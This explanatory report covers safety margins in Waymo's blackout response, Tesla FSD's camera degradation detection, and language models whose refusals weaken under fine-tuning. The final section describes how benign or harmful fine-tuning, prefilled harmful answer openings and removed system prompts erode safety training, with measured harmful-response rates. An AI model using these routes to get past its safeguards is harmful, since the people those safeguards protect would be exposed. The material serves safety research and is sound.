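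In a blackout, all the cars face the same problem at once. If each car's chance of sending a request doubles to 10%, the average rises to 84 requests a minute, the overload in the queue example. The calculation did not show this because it assumed that the cars send requests independently.

Even a weak correlation between the cars' requests makes overload much more likely. If the requests of any two cars have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of cars. With 840 cars and a correlation of 0.01, that factor is about 9.4. The standard deviation rises to about 19, β falls to about 1.4, and the chance of exceeding capacity in a given minute rises to about 7%. The bell curve is only a rough approximation here, but the increase is so large that the error hardly matters.

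When requests are independent, their total varies less, relative to its size, as the fleet grows, so a growing company can easily assume it needs fewer workers per car. Correlated requests remove most of that saving, which is why electricity grids, for example, size their reserves for the sudden loss of a large source.

The blackout also affected several safeguards at once. It knocked out traffic signals, cut power to Waymo's facilities and increased the city's emergency calls. The hotline was supposed to help responders when a car got stuck, but SFCTA reports that Waymo also blamed the surge in remote assistance requests for slow answers on the hotline.

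The cars' fallback of waiting when uncertain also contributed. According to Waymo, its cars recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases, so poor vision was not the main problem. Waiting is usually the cautious choice for one uncertain car, but many cars waiting in traffic lanes create a new hazard. Smith says that a system whose cars pause in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't should arguably count as level 3 on the industry's automation scale. Level 3 assumes that a person will step in when needed, while a level 4 system has to reach a safe state by itself.

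Waymo could have estimated its safety margin in advance. It could have used smaller outages to calculate how many requests its cars sent per crossing at a dark signal. It could then have multiplied that rate by the number of such crossings its current fleet would make per minute in a large blackout, and compared the result with the number of requests its staff could answer per minute. A rehearsal with simulated requests would also have tested the hotline.

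### Waymo's changes

In its January filing, Waymo described two technical remedies already in place. An internal alert now reports sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. At the March hearing, the company also cited more training for hotline staff and a system that handles the most urgent problems first. Its representative Sam Cooper admitted that "we did not perform well" and said a line of communication would now always stay open for large events.

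Marking the region is the stronger of the two technical remedies because it addresses why the requests are correlated. In the invented example, if it brought each car's chance of making a request back down from 10% to 5%, the load would fall from 84 requests a minute to 42, which the 70 workers could easily handle. The alert only shortens the time until someone notices. Neither remedy adds workers, and at the hearing Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity.

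When cars ask fewer questions, people also make fewer checks at junctions without working signals. Waymo introduced these checks to stop cars from crossing when they shouldn't. None of its accounts includes the number of times a worker told a car to stay put, a figure that would show how much safety the checks added.

A marked blackout region also doesn't help with other events that affect the whole fleet. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge in heavy holiday traffic and had to be towed, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. As in the blackout, one event used up a reserve in many cars at once, but this time the reserve was battery charge.

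### Whether new rules are needed

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout had apparently revealed an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

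The figures support Koopman on the shortage of help, and the queue example shows why an earlier suspension would have mattered. But the line between operations and software is less clear, because Waymo designed the cars to request checks readily. That rule suited a small fleet but put a heavy load on staff as the fleet grew, and Waymo acknowledges in its blog post that it is now refining the checks "to match our current scale".

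Waymo told the Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that needed to be addressed in the current rulemaking. It said its cars had mostly handled the outage and that it had already identified improvements. The city wants emergency plans to be mandatory, with requirements that increase with fleet size, joint exercises, and access to data on where cars stop and for how long. It argues that companies cooperate best while they are waiting for a permit.

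The dispute over data partly supports the city's argument. At the January hearing, Waymo claimed that even the number of stops was confidential, and the judge asked how that could be. The company released the figure three weeks later, but the city still can't see the length and location of each stop, so it can't independently check whether the remedies would be enough for a larger emergency.

CPUC records show that the Commission questioned Waymo in January and collected the written accounts, and that Commissioner Matthew Baker defined the issues for the rulemaking on 14 April. Meanwhile, Waymo requested permission to expand on 28 January, and Commission staff approved the request with effect from 14 August (CPUC, 2026). The approval lets Waymo offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego and in more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles (Campbell, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento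 and San Diego*, 2026). Labour unions and safety advocates had objected, partly because of faults that had blocked first responders (Los Angeles Times, *'I feel safer around a Waymo.'*, 2026).

In September Baker proposed the first set of new rules, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026). It covers airports, permits, new vehicle types and the disclosure of operating areas, but sets no requirements for blackouts, stopped cars or the number of remote workers. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) reports that the Commission voted 5–0 on 3 December to adopt a decision on the topics the proposal covers. The proposal left the wider proceeding open, so the Commission may still take up the city's request.

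Other state bodies have acted more directly. On 28 April, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Officials can also electronically order cars to keep out of an area. A state law, SB 1246, adds penalties for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes during emergencies. It also requires companies to tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure and to have local technicians who can assist on site. The law will not take effect until 1 July 2028.

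An earlier version of SB 1246 would have regulated the reserve by setting a minimum number of remote workers per vehicle. According to the California Legislature, an amendment eased that minimum from one worker for every three vehicles to one for every five. Even the easier ratio would require 600 workers for 3,000 vehicles in service, more than eight times the number Waymo reported in February. In the hypothetical blackout, 840 cars would have 168 workers and use only half of the workers' capacity, and on an ordinary day three quarters of it would go unused. Engadget's summary of the signed law mentions no such ratio.

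## Driver-assistance cameras in glare, fog and dust

Waymo's cars can get help from remote workers, but the only backup for a car running Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is its driver. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. It relies on cameras alone to perceive the road, so sun glare, fog or dust can eliminate its safety margin within seconds. The system then has to detect that visibility is too poor and warn the driver in time. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating whether FSD does this since October 2024.

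### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes that Tesla had reported under an order covering all carmakers. In each, a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD switched on. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), sun glare, fog and airborne dust were among the causes of the poor visibility. One car killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA wanted to know how well FSD detects poor visibility and responds to it, whether similar crashes had happened, and what Tesla had changed in the system since.

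The fatal crash happened in November 2023 on Interstate 17 in Arizona, just after 5 PM, close to sunset. According to the state police account in Lincoln Daily News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, two vehicles had collided and were blocking a lane, and two people got out of a Toyota to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene.

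On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes an investigation or seeks a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with six more recent incidents still to be examined. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

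In 2024 NHTSA suspected that FSD failed to react properly to poor visibility. It now suspects a narrower defect in the degradation detection system, the software that should detect when the cameras' view is impaired and alert the driver. Tesla introduced this software when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after submitting a report on the fatal crash seven months earlier. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

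The count of nine may be too low. In its summary closing the first phase, NHTSA writes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, which could have led to under-reporting.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked which kinds of poor visibility FSD can't recognise, how far the cameras can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to alert the driver. The answers were due on 12 August, but *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of them. The answers about detection distances and unrecognised conditions were still due on 12 August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), whose timeline of the Tesla investigations runs to October, lists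 no recall in this case. NHTSA has raised concerns, but its engineering analysis is still an investigation and doesn't establish a defect.

### Tesla's position

Tesla has kept much of its defence confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire response, so no public version exists. Tesla also sought confidentiality for data on 22 reported incidents in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). Tesla's public position comes mainly from its manual, its executives' statements and its crash statistics.

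Tesla warns in its manual, under *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, that low light, rain, snow, direct sun or fog can significantly degrade performance. A footnote on its website adds that the driver must actively supervise and that FSD does not make the car autonomous.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation from glare. If this means that the software reads raw sensor values, it may preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. But it can't recover detail from parts of the sensor that sunlight has saturated, and glare was only one of the conditions in the crashes. Tesla's own analysis of the nine crashes found that its updated degradation detection might have affected only three of them.

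Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended removing radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. But he argued that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar added more noise than useful signal. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, says such radars are now widely available.

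Earlier in the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA the internal document mentioned in Electrek's headline. NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has requested all the underlying material. Electrek infers that Tesla knew radar would catch what cameras miss. That is possible, but the document's contents aren't public, and its title alone is weak evidence.

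### A margin in metres

The detection distances that NHTSA requested would make it possible to calculate a safety margin. For a car approaching a stationary vehicle, the capacity is the distance at which the cameras can detect that vehicle, and the load is the distance the car needs to stop.

Tesla's figures aren't public, so this example uses invented ones. In uniform fog, an object loses the same fraction of its remaining contrast with every metre of distance. Visibility, V, is commonly defined as the distance at which a dark object keeps 5% of its contrast, so at distance d it keeps 0.05^(d/V) of its contrast. If the software needs 20% contrast to detect a vehicle, it can detect one up to about 0.54 × V away.

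Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Braking takes 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres. If the software reacts in half a second, the car covers another 15 metres first and needs 90 metres in total. If a driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond to an alert, the car needs 150 metres.

| Visibility | Detection distance | Margin if the software brakes | Margin if the driver brakes after an alert |
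|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 537 m | 447 m | 387 m |
| 400 m | 215 m | 125 m | 65 m |
| 200 m | 107 m | 17 m | −43 m |
| 100 m | 54 m | −36 m | −96 m |

The last column assumes that the alert comes when the cameras first detect the vehicle. As visibility drops from 1,000 metres to 200, the software can still stop the car in time, so nothing unusual would appear in collision records. Below about 168 metres it can't, so the failure is abrupt. Slowing down restores the margin. At a visibility of 100 metres, a car at about 80 km/h could stop within the 54 metres it can see. But the software has to detect the loss of visibility first, which is why degradation detection matters so much.

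### Distance to the decision boundary

Researchers usually measure an image classifier's margin as the distance to the nearest decision boundary, meaning the size of the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer. They usually calculate that size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

If the boundary is flat, the distance to it is g/s, where g is the lead of the winning answer's score over the runner-up's and s is the fastest rate at which a change to the picture can reduce that lead. For example, if the lead is 10 points and shrinks by at most 5 points per unit of change, the distance is 2.

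DeepFool, a method from 2016, estimates the smallest change to a picture that would change a neural network's answer. The network's decision boundaries are curved, so DeepFool estimates the distance as if the boundary were flat, moves the picture that far, and repeats until the answer changes. The result is only an upper limit on the smallest change needed, because the search may have missed a smaller one.

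This distance is of little use in the Tesla case because it measures the worst change an attacker could find rather than the effect of dust or sunlight on a picture. The method also requires access to the model, or at least to a large number of its outputs, so a regulator would depend on Tesla's cooperation.

A tester can instead thicken the fog in an image step by step and note when the software stops detecting the vehicle ahead. Metres of visibility are one useful measure of how thick the fog is at that point.

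### Corruption tests

In a corruption test, a program adds fog, blur or noise to thousands of pictures at graded levels of severity, and the tester records the share of wrong answers at each level. Hendrycks and Dietterich established the format in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels each.

Testers often publish one average over all levels, but the average conceals how a model fails. Two invented models show this:

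| Severity of fog | Errors of model A | Errors of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 15% |
| 2 | 7% | 20% |
| 3 | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 70% | 35% |
| Average | 25% | 25% |

Model A is better in light fog but fails abruptly after level 3, while model B gets steadily worse. If the application tolerates 10% errors and fog is usually at level 2, model A has a margin of one level and model B has none.

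Such tests are more relevant to the Tesla crashes than boundary distances are, but they cover only the corruptions on the list. ImageNet-C includes fog and increased brightness, but not low sun shining into a lens or airborne dust. Its fog is a pattern laid over the whole picture regardless of depth. Real fog hides a distant vehicle more than a near one, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still detect stationary traffic too late. Each severity level is a program setting, and a tester has to compare it with photographs taken in real fog to convert it to metres of visibility.

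Most of these benchmarks also score single pictures, each with one correct label. A car receives continuous video, in which a vehicle it has already detected may disappear in glare. A relevant test would replay whole drives with added glare, fog and dust and record how often FSD lost the vehicle ahead, whether the driver got an alert, and how many seconds remained. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any such results it has for each condition.

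### Certified radius by randomised smoothing

A search for the nearest boundary can always miss a weak spot. *Randomised smoothing* instead guarantees a radius within which no change can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard formula for this radius in 2019.

The method makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). The model classifies each copy, and the most frequent answer wins. This vote is a new classifier, the smoothed one. If the top class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then no change smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

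R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud around the original, with a spread of σ in every direction. A flat boundary with 90% of the cloud on one side is 1.28σ from the centre. Moving the picture straight towards the boundary by that distance reduces the majority to exactly half, and any further movement changes the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed that, for the same 90% majority, no other shape of boundary lets a smaller movement change the answer. The factor of 1.28 is also the reliability index β from the first section for a failure probability of 10%, so the radius is β times σ.

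The tester has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If 900 out of 1,000 copies get the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius to about 0.56. The vote also requires a lot of computation in a moving car. With 30 pictures per second and 1,000 copies of each, every camera would need 30,000 classifications per second. A larger σ can increase the radius, but with too much noise the model can no longer classify the picture correctly.

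A certified radius of 0.64 is also very small compared with the change that weather can make to an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.64 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image shifts each value by about 0.012, or three of the usual 255 brightness steps. Fog that halves the contrast moves every value halfway towards the grey of the fog. If the values typically differ from that grey by 0.4, each shifts by 0.2, and the total change is 0.2 × √3,072, or about 11, which is 17 times the certified radius. The gap is far wider for a road camera with millions of pixel values.

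The certificate therefore gives no guarantee in fog, glare or dust. In principle, a tester could randomise the density of simulated fog instead of the pixel values and obtain a radius measured in fog density. That guarantee would hold only for fog generated by the simulation's formula.

A certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If dust hides a stationary car and the model classifies the road as clear, a large radius means only that small changes to the image won't correct the mistake. In very poor visibility, the answer should change from "clear road" to "cannot see".

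### What road mileage shows about rare conditions

Tesla's main public evidence for the safety of FSD is the distance its cars travel between collisions. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) summarises the company's figures. Cars with FSD engaged travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision (one that sets off an airbag), compared with Tesla's estimate of about 699,000 miles for the US average. Manually driven Teslas with safety features such as automatic emergency braking switched on travelled about 2.1 million. The comparison with manually driven Teslas is fairer and reduces FSD's advantage from roughly sevenfold to between 2.4 and 2.7 times.

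The data may also omit some of the most serious crashes. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, Tesla receives no data when a crash is severe enough to disable the car's communications.

Even complete figures would be a poor measure of FSD's safety in fog. Suppose one mile in a thousand involves severe fog, glare or dust, and that FSD is 20 times as likely to crash there as in clear conditions. If it goes 5.4 million miles between major collisions in clear conditions, it goes only 270,000 in poor visibility, which is worse than Tesla's estimate for the average US driver. Yet the average across all conditions drops only to about 5.3 million miles, well within the range that Tesla reports.

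To show from mileage alone, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate in poor visibility is no worse than one in 5.4 million miles, Tesla would need about 16 million miles in such conditions without a collision. If one mile in a thousand is driven in poor visibility, that would take about 16 billion miles of driving in total.

NHTSA's count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles doesn't show how often cars using FSD crash in glare, fog or dust, because the vehicle count includes every Tesla in the US that has ever run FSD, however briefly. A crash rate would require the number of miles those cars drove with FSD in these conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility, so even a full answer won't provide this number.

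### The operating range as a buffer

A manufacturer can also state the conditions a system is meant for, called its *operational design domain* or *operating range*. The range provides a safety buffer if it ends well before the conditions in which the system fails. The hypothetical car above could stop in time with visibility as low as 168 metres. If the manufacturer ended the operating range at a visibility of 400 metres, the software would have a margin of 125 metres at that limit, and the driver would have 65.

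The buffer protects people only if the car detects that it is leaving the range. Suppose visibility falls from 400 metres to 168 over the next 300 metres of road, which the car covers in ten seconds. If the software takes four seconds to recognise the fog and one more to issue an alert, and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond, braking begins with 2.5 seconds to spare. If recognition takes eight seconds, braking begins 1.5 seconds too late. NHTSA has asked Tesla for these intervals, including how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after first sight of it and how long after an alert FSD switches off.

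Tesla's manual names conditions that can degrade performance, but the warning doesn't specify how severe they must be before drivers should stop using FSD. Some of Tesla's public statements suggest there is no limit. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 of the company's statements, including the claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's statement that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each one implies more capability than the system has. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to be ready to take over in fog.

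A more sensitive detector would give earlier warnings but also more false ones. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute out of a thousand. Over 100,000 minutes, a detector that catches 95% of the dangerous minutes and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others will issue 95 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in 20 is correct, and drivers will probably learn to ignore the alerts. A stricter threshold might reduce the false alarms to 100 but catch only 60 of the 100 dangerous minutes.

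NHTSA has asked Tesla about changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, which suggests that Tesla has faced this tradeoff too. In 2024 Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any studies of the effect on drivers. Without the chime, the alert may annoy drivers less, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen can miss it.

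In a camera-only car, degradation detection relies on the same cameras that glare has blinded, so a common-cause failure can affect both the view of the road and the warning about it. Changing the detection threshold cannot remove this weakness. Musk objects to using radar for driving, where the software has to decide which sensor to rely on when radar and cameras disagree. The software would not have to make that choice if it used radar only as a check. If radar detected a large object where the cameras showed an empty road, the disagreement alone would justify an alert, although false echoes would add to the false alarms.

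Without a second kind of sensor, the last safeguard is a driver who is watching the road. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to early users on 21 November 2026. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the camera that checks the driver's attention now works more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses. Tesla also made the checks less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles, where a car travels farthest before an inattentive driver reacts.

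## Language models that lose safety training when customised or compressed

A language model can lose some of its safety margin even when its users behave as before, because companies change the model itself. They fine-tune a general chatbot on their own examples so that it summarises documents or answers customers, or they compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Both changes can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests, because refusals depend on the same weights as its other skills. Users' wording and the developer's own training updates can also weaken refusals, but they are separate causes.

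### Harmless examples, weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how fine-tuning affected the safety of two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned both on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They also fine-tuned Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about pictures. Each run went through the data once.

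Before and after each run, the researchers gave the model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4, a more capable OpenAI model, graded every reply from 1 to 5. The harmful-response rate here is the share of replies with the worst grade.

| Model | Training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
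| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

For Llama-2 on Alpaca, this means 53 harmful answers out of 330 instead of one. The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own *system prompt*, the instructions that come before every conversation. In every run, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning drew harmful answers more often than other requests.

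Deliberately harmful training data did far more damage, raising GPT-3.5's rate to as much as 91.8%, but the damage from harmless data is easier to overlook. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that turns a chatbot into a tutor for high-school students. If the tutoring works well, the company may assume that the chatbot still refuses harmful requests.

How much safety training a model loses in fine-tuning depends on both the data and the model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama-2 and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on three narrower tasks. Llama-2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on conversation summaries, to 15.4% after database queries, and only to 3.3% after school mathematics. Gemma started at a similar rate, 1.8%, but stayed below 3% on all three tasks.

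### What newer models lose

Later models have the same weakness. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on four harmless tasks in a row: general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. After each task they tested the models with AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The harmful-response rate, averaged over the four stages, was 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.6% for Qwen3-4B. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 answered 2.1% and 3.2% of such requests before any fine-tuning.

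The rates varied so much between stages (by a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points for Llama-3.1) that a test after just one task could have been badly misleading. The researchers put general instructions first to reduce excessive refusals, so they intended some of the loss. All three models are also small, with 4 to 8 billion weights, so the results don't show how much a large commercial model would lose.

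Bach and colleagues then looked for the examples in Dolly that weakened the safety training. They calculated each example's *gradient*, whose length shows how strongly the example changes the weights during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on different sets of 3,000 of the 15,000 examples. The 3,000 with the longest gradients raised the harmful-response rate from 2.1% to 18.4%. A random 3,000 raised it to 12.7%, and 3,000 with gradients close to the median length raised it to 5.8%.

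The examples that pushed the model most were mainly tasks with very short answers, such as sorting items into categories. A chatbot that normally writes long replies has to change its style a lot to match them. A filter that screens training data for harmful content would not flag these examples.

### Why the first few words matter

A terse answer differs from a chatbot's usual reply from the first words, where safety training may have most of its effect. Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of an answer. They call this *shallow safety alignment*.

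Their argument starts from a simple product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

Suppose a model without safety training has an 80% chance of starting a harmful answer and, once it has started, a 90% chance of continuing. It then gives harmful answers 72% of the time. If safety training lowers only the chance of starting, to 0.1%, that rate falls to 0.09% and the model looks almost perfectly safe in tests. But if fine-tuning then raises the chance of starting to 30%, the rate rises to 27%, because the chance of continuing is still 90%.

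Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. Another common method rewards or penalises answers that the model itself produces. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so there is little opportunity to correct what follows one.

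Experiments on Llama-2 support the view that safety training works largely by changing the first few words of an answer. The safety-trained model began 96.1% of its answers to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers made each of its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%, with no change to the model's weights.

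The safety-trained Llama-2 produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when its answer already began with five tokens of harmful text, and in 57.0% when it began with 40. In a token-by-token comparison, the models with and without safety training differed greatly in the first few positions and only slightly later.

Fine-tuning also changes the first tokens of a response most. In a run on harmful data, the rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety more slowly, and there is less direct evidence that it does so by changing the same tokens. The best evidence is an experiment in which protecting those tokens during harmless fine-tuning largely prevented the damage.

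Models still seem to have the information they need to refuse later in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activations distinguish harmful from harmless content more clearly as the answer gets longer. This distinction appears mainly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and is much weaker in the answer's own tokens. The model therefore seems to fail because this information has too little influence on its output.

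Developers can train models to stay safe beyond the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2 further training that included 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When an answer began with five harmful tokens, the retrained model continued harmfully in 2.8% of cases, compared with 42.1% for the original, with little loss of general ability. It also lost less safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppresses unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method.

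### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues measured safety margins in models' weights rather than in the token probabilities of their answers. They randomly changed the weights of four open chatbots and tested each altered copy with 80 harmful requests from AdvBench.

A model consists of many layers, and some have much larger weights than others. A change of fixed size would be trivial for one layer and ruinous for another, so the researchers scaled it to each layer:

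new weights of layer i = θᵢ + α × ‖θᵢ‖ × dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖

θᵢ denotes the layer's original weights, and dᵢ an equally long list of random numbers. The double bars mean size, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squares. With α = 0.1, each layer changes by 10% of its own size in a random direction.

As α grew, refusals at first stayed as reliable as in the original model, then collapsed almost at once beyond a certain point. Peng and colleagues call the region in which refusals hold the *safety basin*. Scores on tests of mathematics, history and policy declined gradually from the start. A company that checks only how well its model does its job therefore can't tell how close the model is to the point where refusals collapse.

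To compare models, the researchers defined a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − harmful-response rate in %)

The average covers values of α between −0.5 and 0.5, and three random directions were enough for a stable result. A model that refuses everything when α is between −0.4 and 0.4, and nothing outside that range, would score 80, while a model whose refusals end at 0.1 in either direction would score 20.

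The published formula, however, has an extra condition that appears to exclude altered copies that answer every request. If so, both invented models would score 100, because only copies inside the basin would count. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest separate measures of width for future work.

They also gave the unaltered models all 520 requests in AdvBench:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | VISAGE |
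|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2 (0.38%) | 90.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1 (0.19%) | 85.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 6 (1.15%) | 82.0 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 13 (2.5%) | 73.3 or 77.4 |

All four models would pass an ordinary safety test, but their basins differed in width and depth, which a test of the unaltered model cannot show. But the paper gives two scores for Vicuna that differ by about as much as the scores of Llama-2 and Mistral do, so small differences in VISAGE scores mean little.

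The system prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Removing the default prompt from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 cut its safety score from 74.1 to 20.8, while Llama-2's score fell only from 85.3 to 80.7. A company that replaces a default prompt with its own may therefore lose much of the model's safety margin before changing any weights.

### Whether the score predicts damage from fine-tuning

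Peng and colleagues offer thin evidence for their claim that VISAGE shows how risky fine-tuning will be before anyone does it. They fine-tuned only two of the four models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, and only on sets of harmful examples. After fine-tuning on the smallest set, Llama-2 answered 85.2% of the 520 requests and Vicuna 89.2%. After the largest, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. Llama-2, which had the higher VISAGE score, did slightly better each time, but both models had lost most of their refusals. Two models are too few to establish a relationship between score and risk, and the test did not directly measure the effect of harmless data.

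The 2026 experiments on Dolly add mixed evidence. Within each model, VISAGE fell as the harmful-response rate rose. Qwen2.5's score dropped from 78.5 to 65.5 after fine-tuning on the median examples, 57.0 on random ones and 48.8 on those that pushed the weights hardest. Fine-tuning therefore shrank the safety basin, so further updates would start with less margin.

But the starting scores did not predict which model would lose more. Qwen2.5 started with a higher score than Llama-3.1 (78.5 against 67.7), yet had a higher harmful-response rate after training on random examples (12.7% against 9.8%). In the four-task sequence, Llama-3.1 had the higher rate. Bach and colleagues adjusted the range of α for each model, so their scores may be unsuitable for comparing models.

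### Fine-tuning does not move in random directions

Random changes can make safety training look more robust than it is for a more basic reason. Like random noise in an image, a random change to billions of weights has almost no component along any particular direction, including the one in which training moves the model. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that random directions fail to capture the movement of a fine-tuning run, so they plot it along the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones.

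Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of moving Qwen2.5-7B's weights in several kinds of direction. Random directions showed a broad basin, a region in which performance barely changes. At one level of noise, the researchers found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of all directions left the model's safety score unchanged. But a very small step in the worst direction they could find destroyed every ability they tested.

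Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. The basin towards the developer's own later version of the model, trained on similar data, looked much like the basin in a random direction. It was narrower and had steeper sides in the direction of fine-tuning for a single pass through the Alpaca dataset. In the direction of fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data, refusals collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge remained intact. The Alpaca result matters most for ordinary customers because it means testing random directions can overestimate their safety margin.

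Chen and colleagues also found basins for general abilities such as mathematics and coding, whereas Peng's group saw a gradual decline. Scoring methods may explain part of the difference. Chen's group found a basin when they marked complete answers right or wrong, but a smooth change when they used the probabilities the model assigned to answers. If the same holds for refusals, the probability of a refusal could fall measurably before the number of refusals changes, and testers could use this drop as an early warning.

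### A guarantee based on the size of the basin

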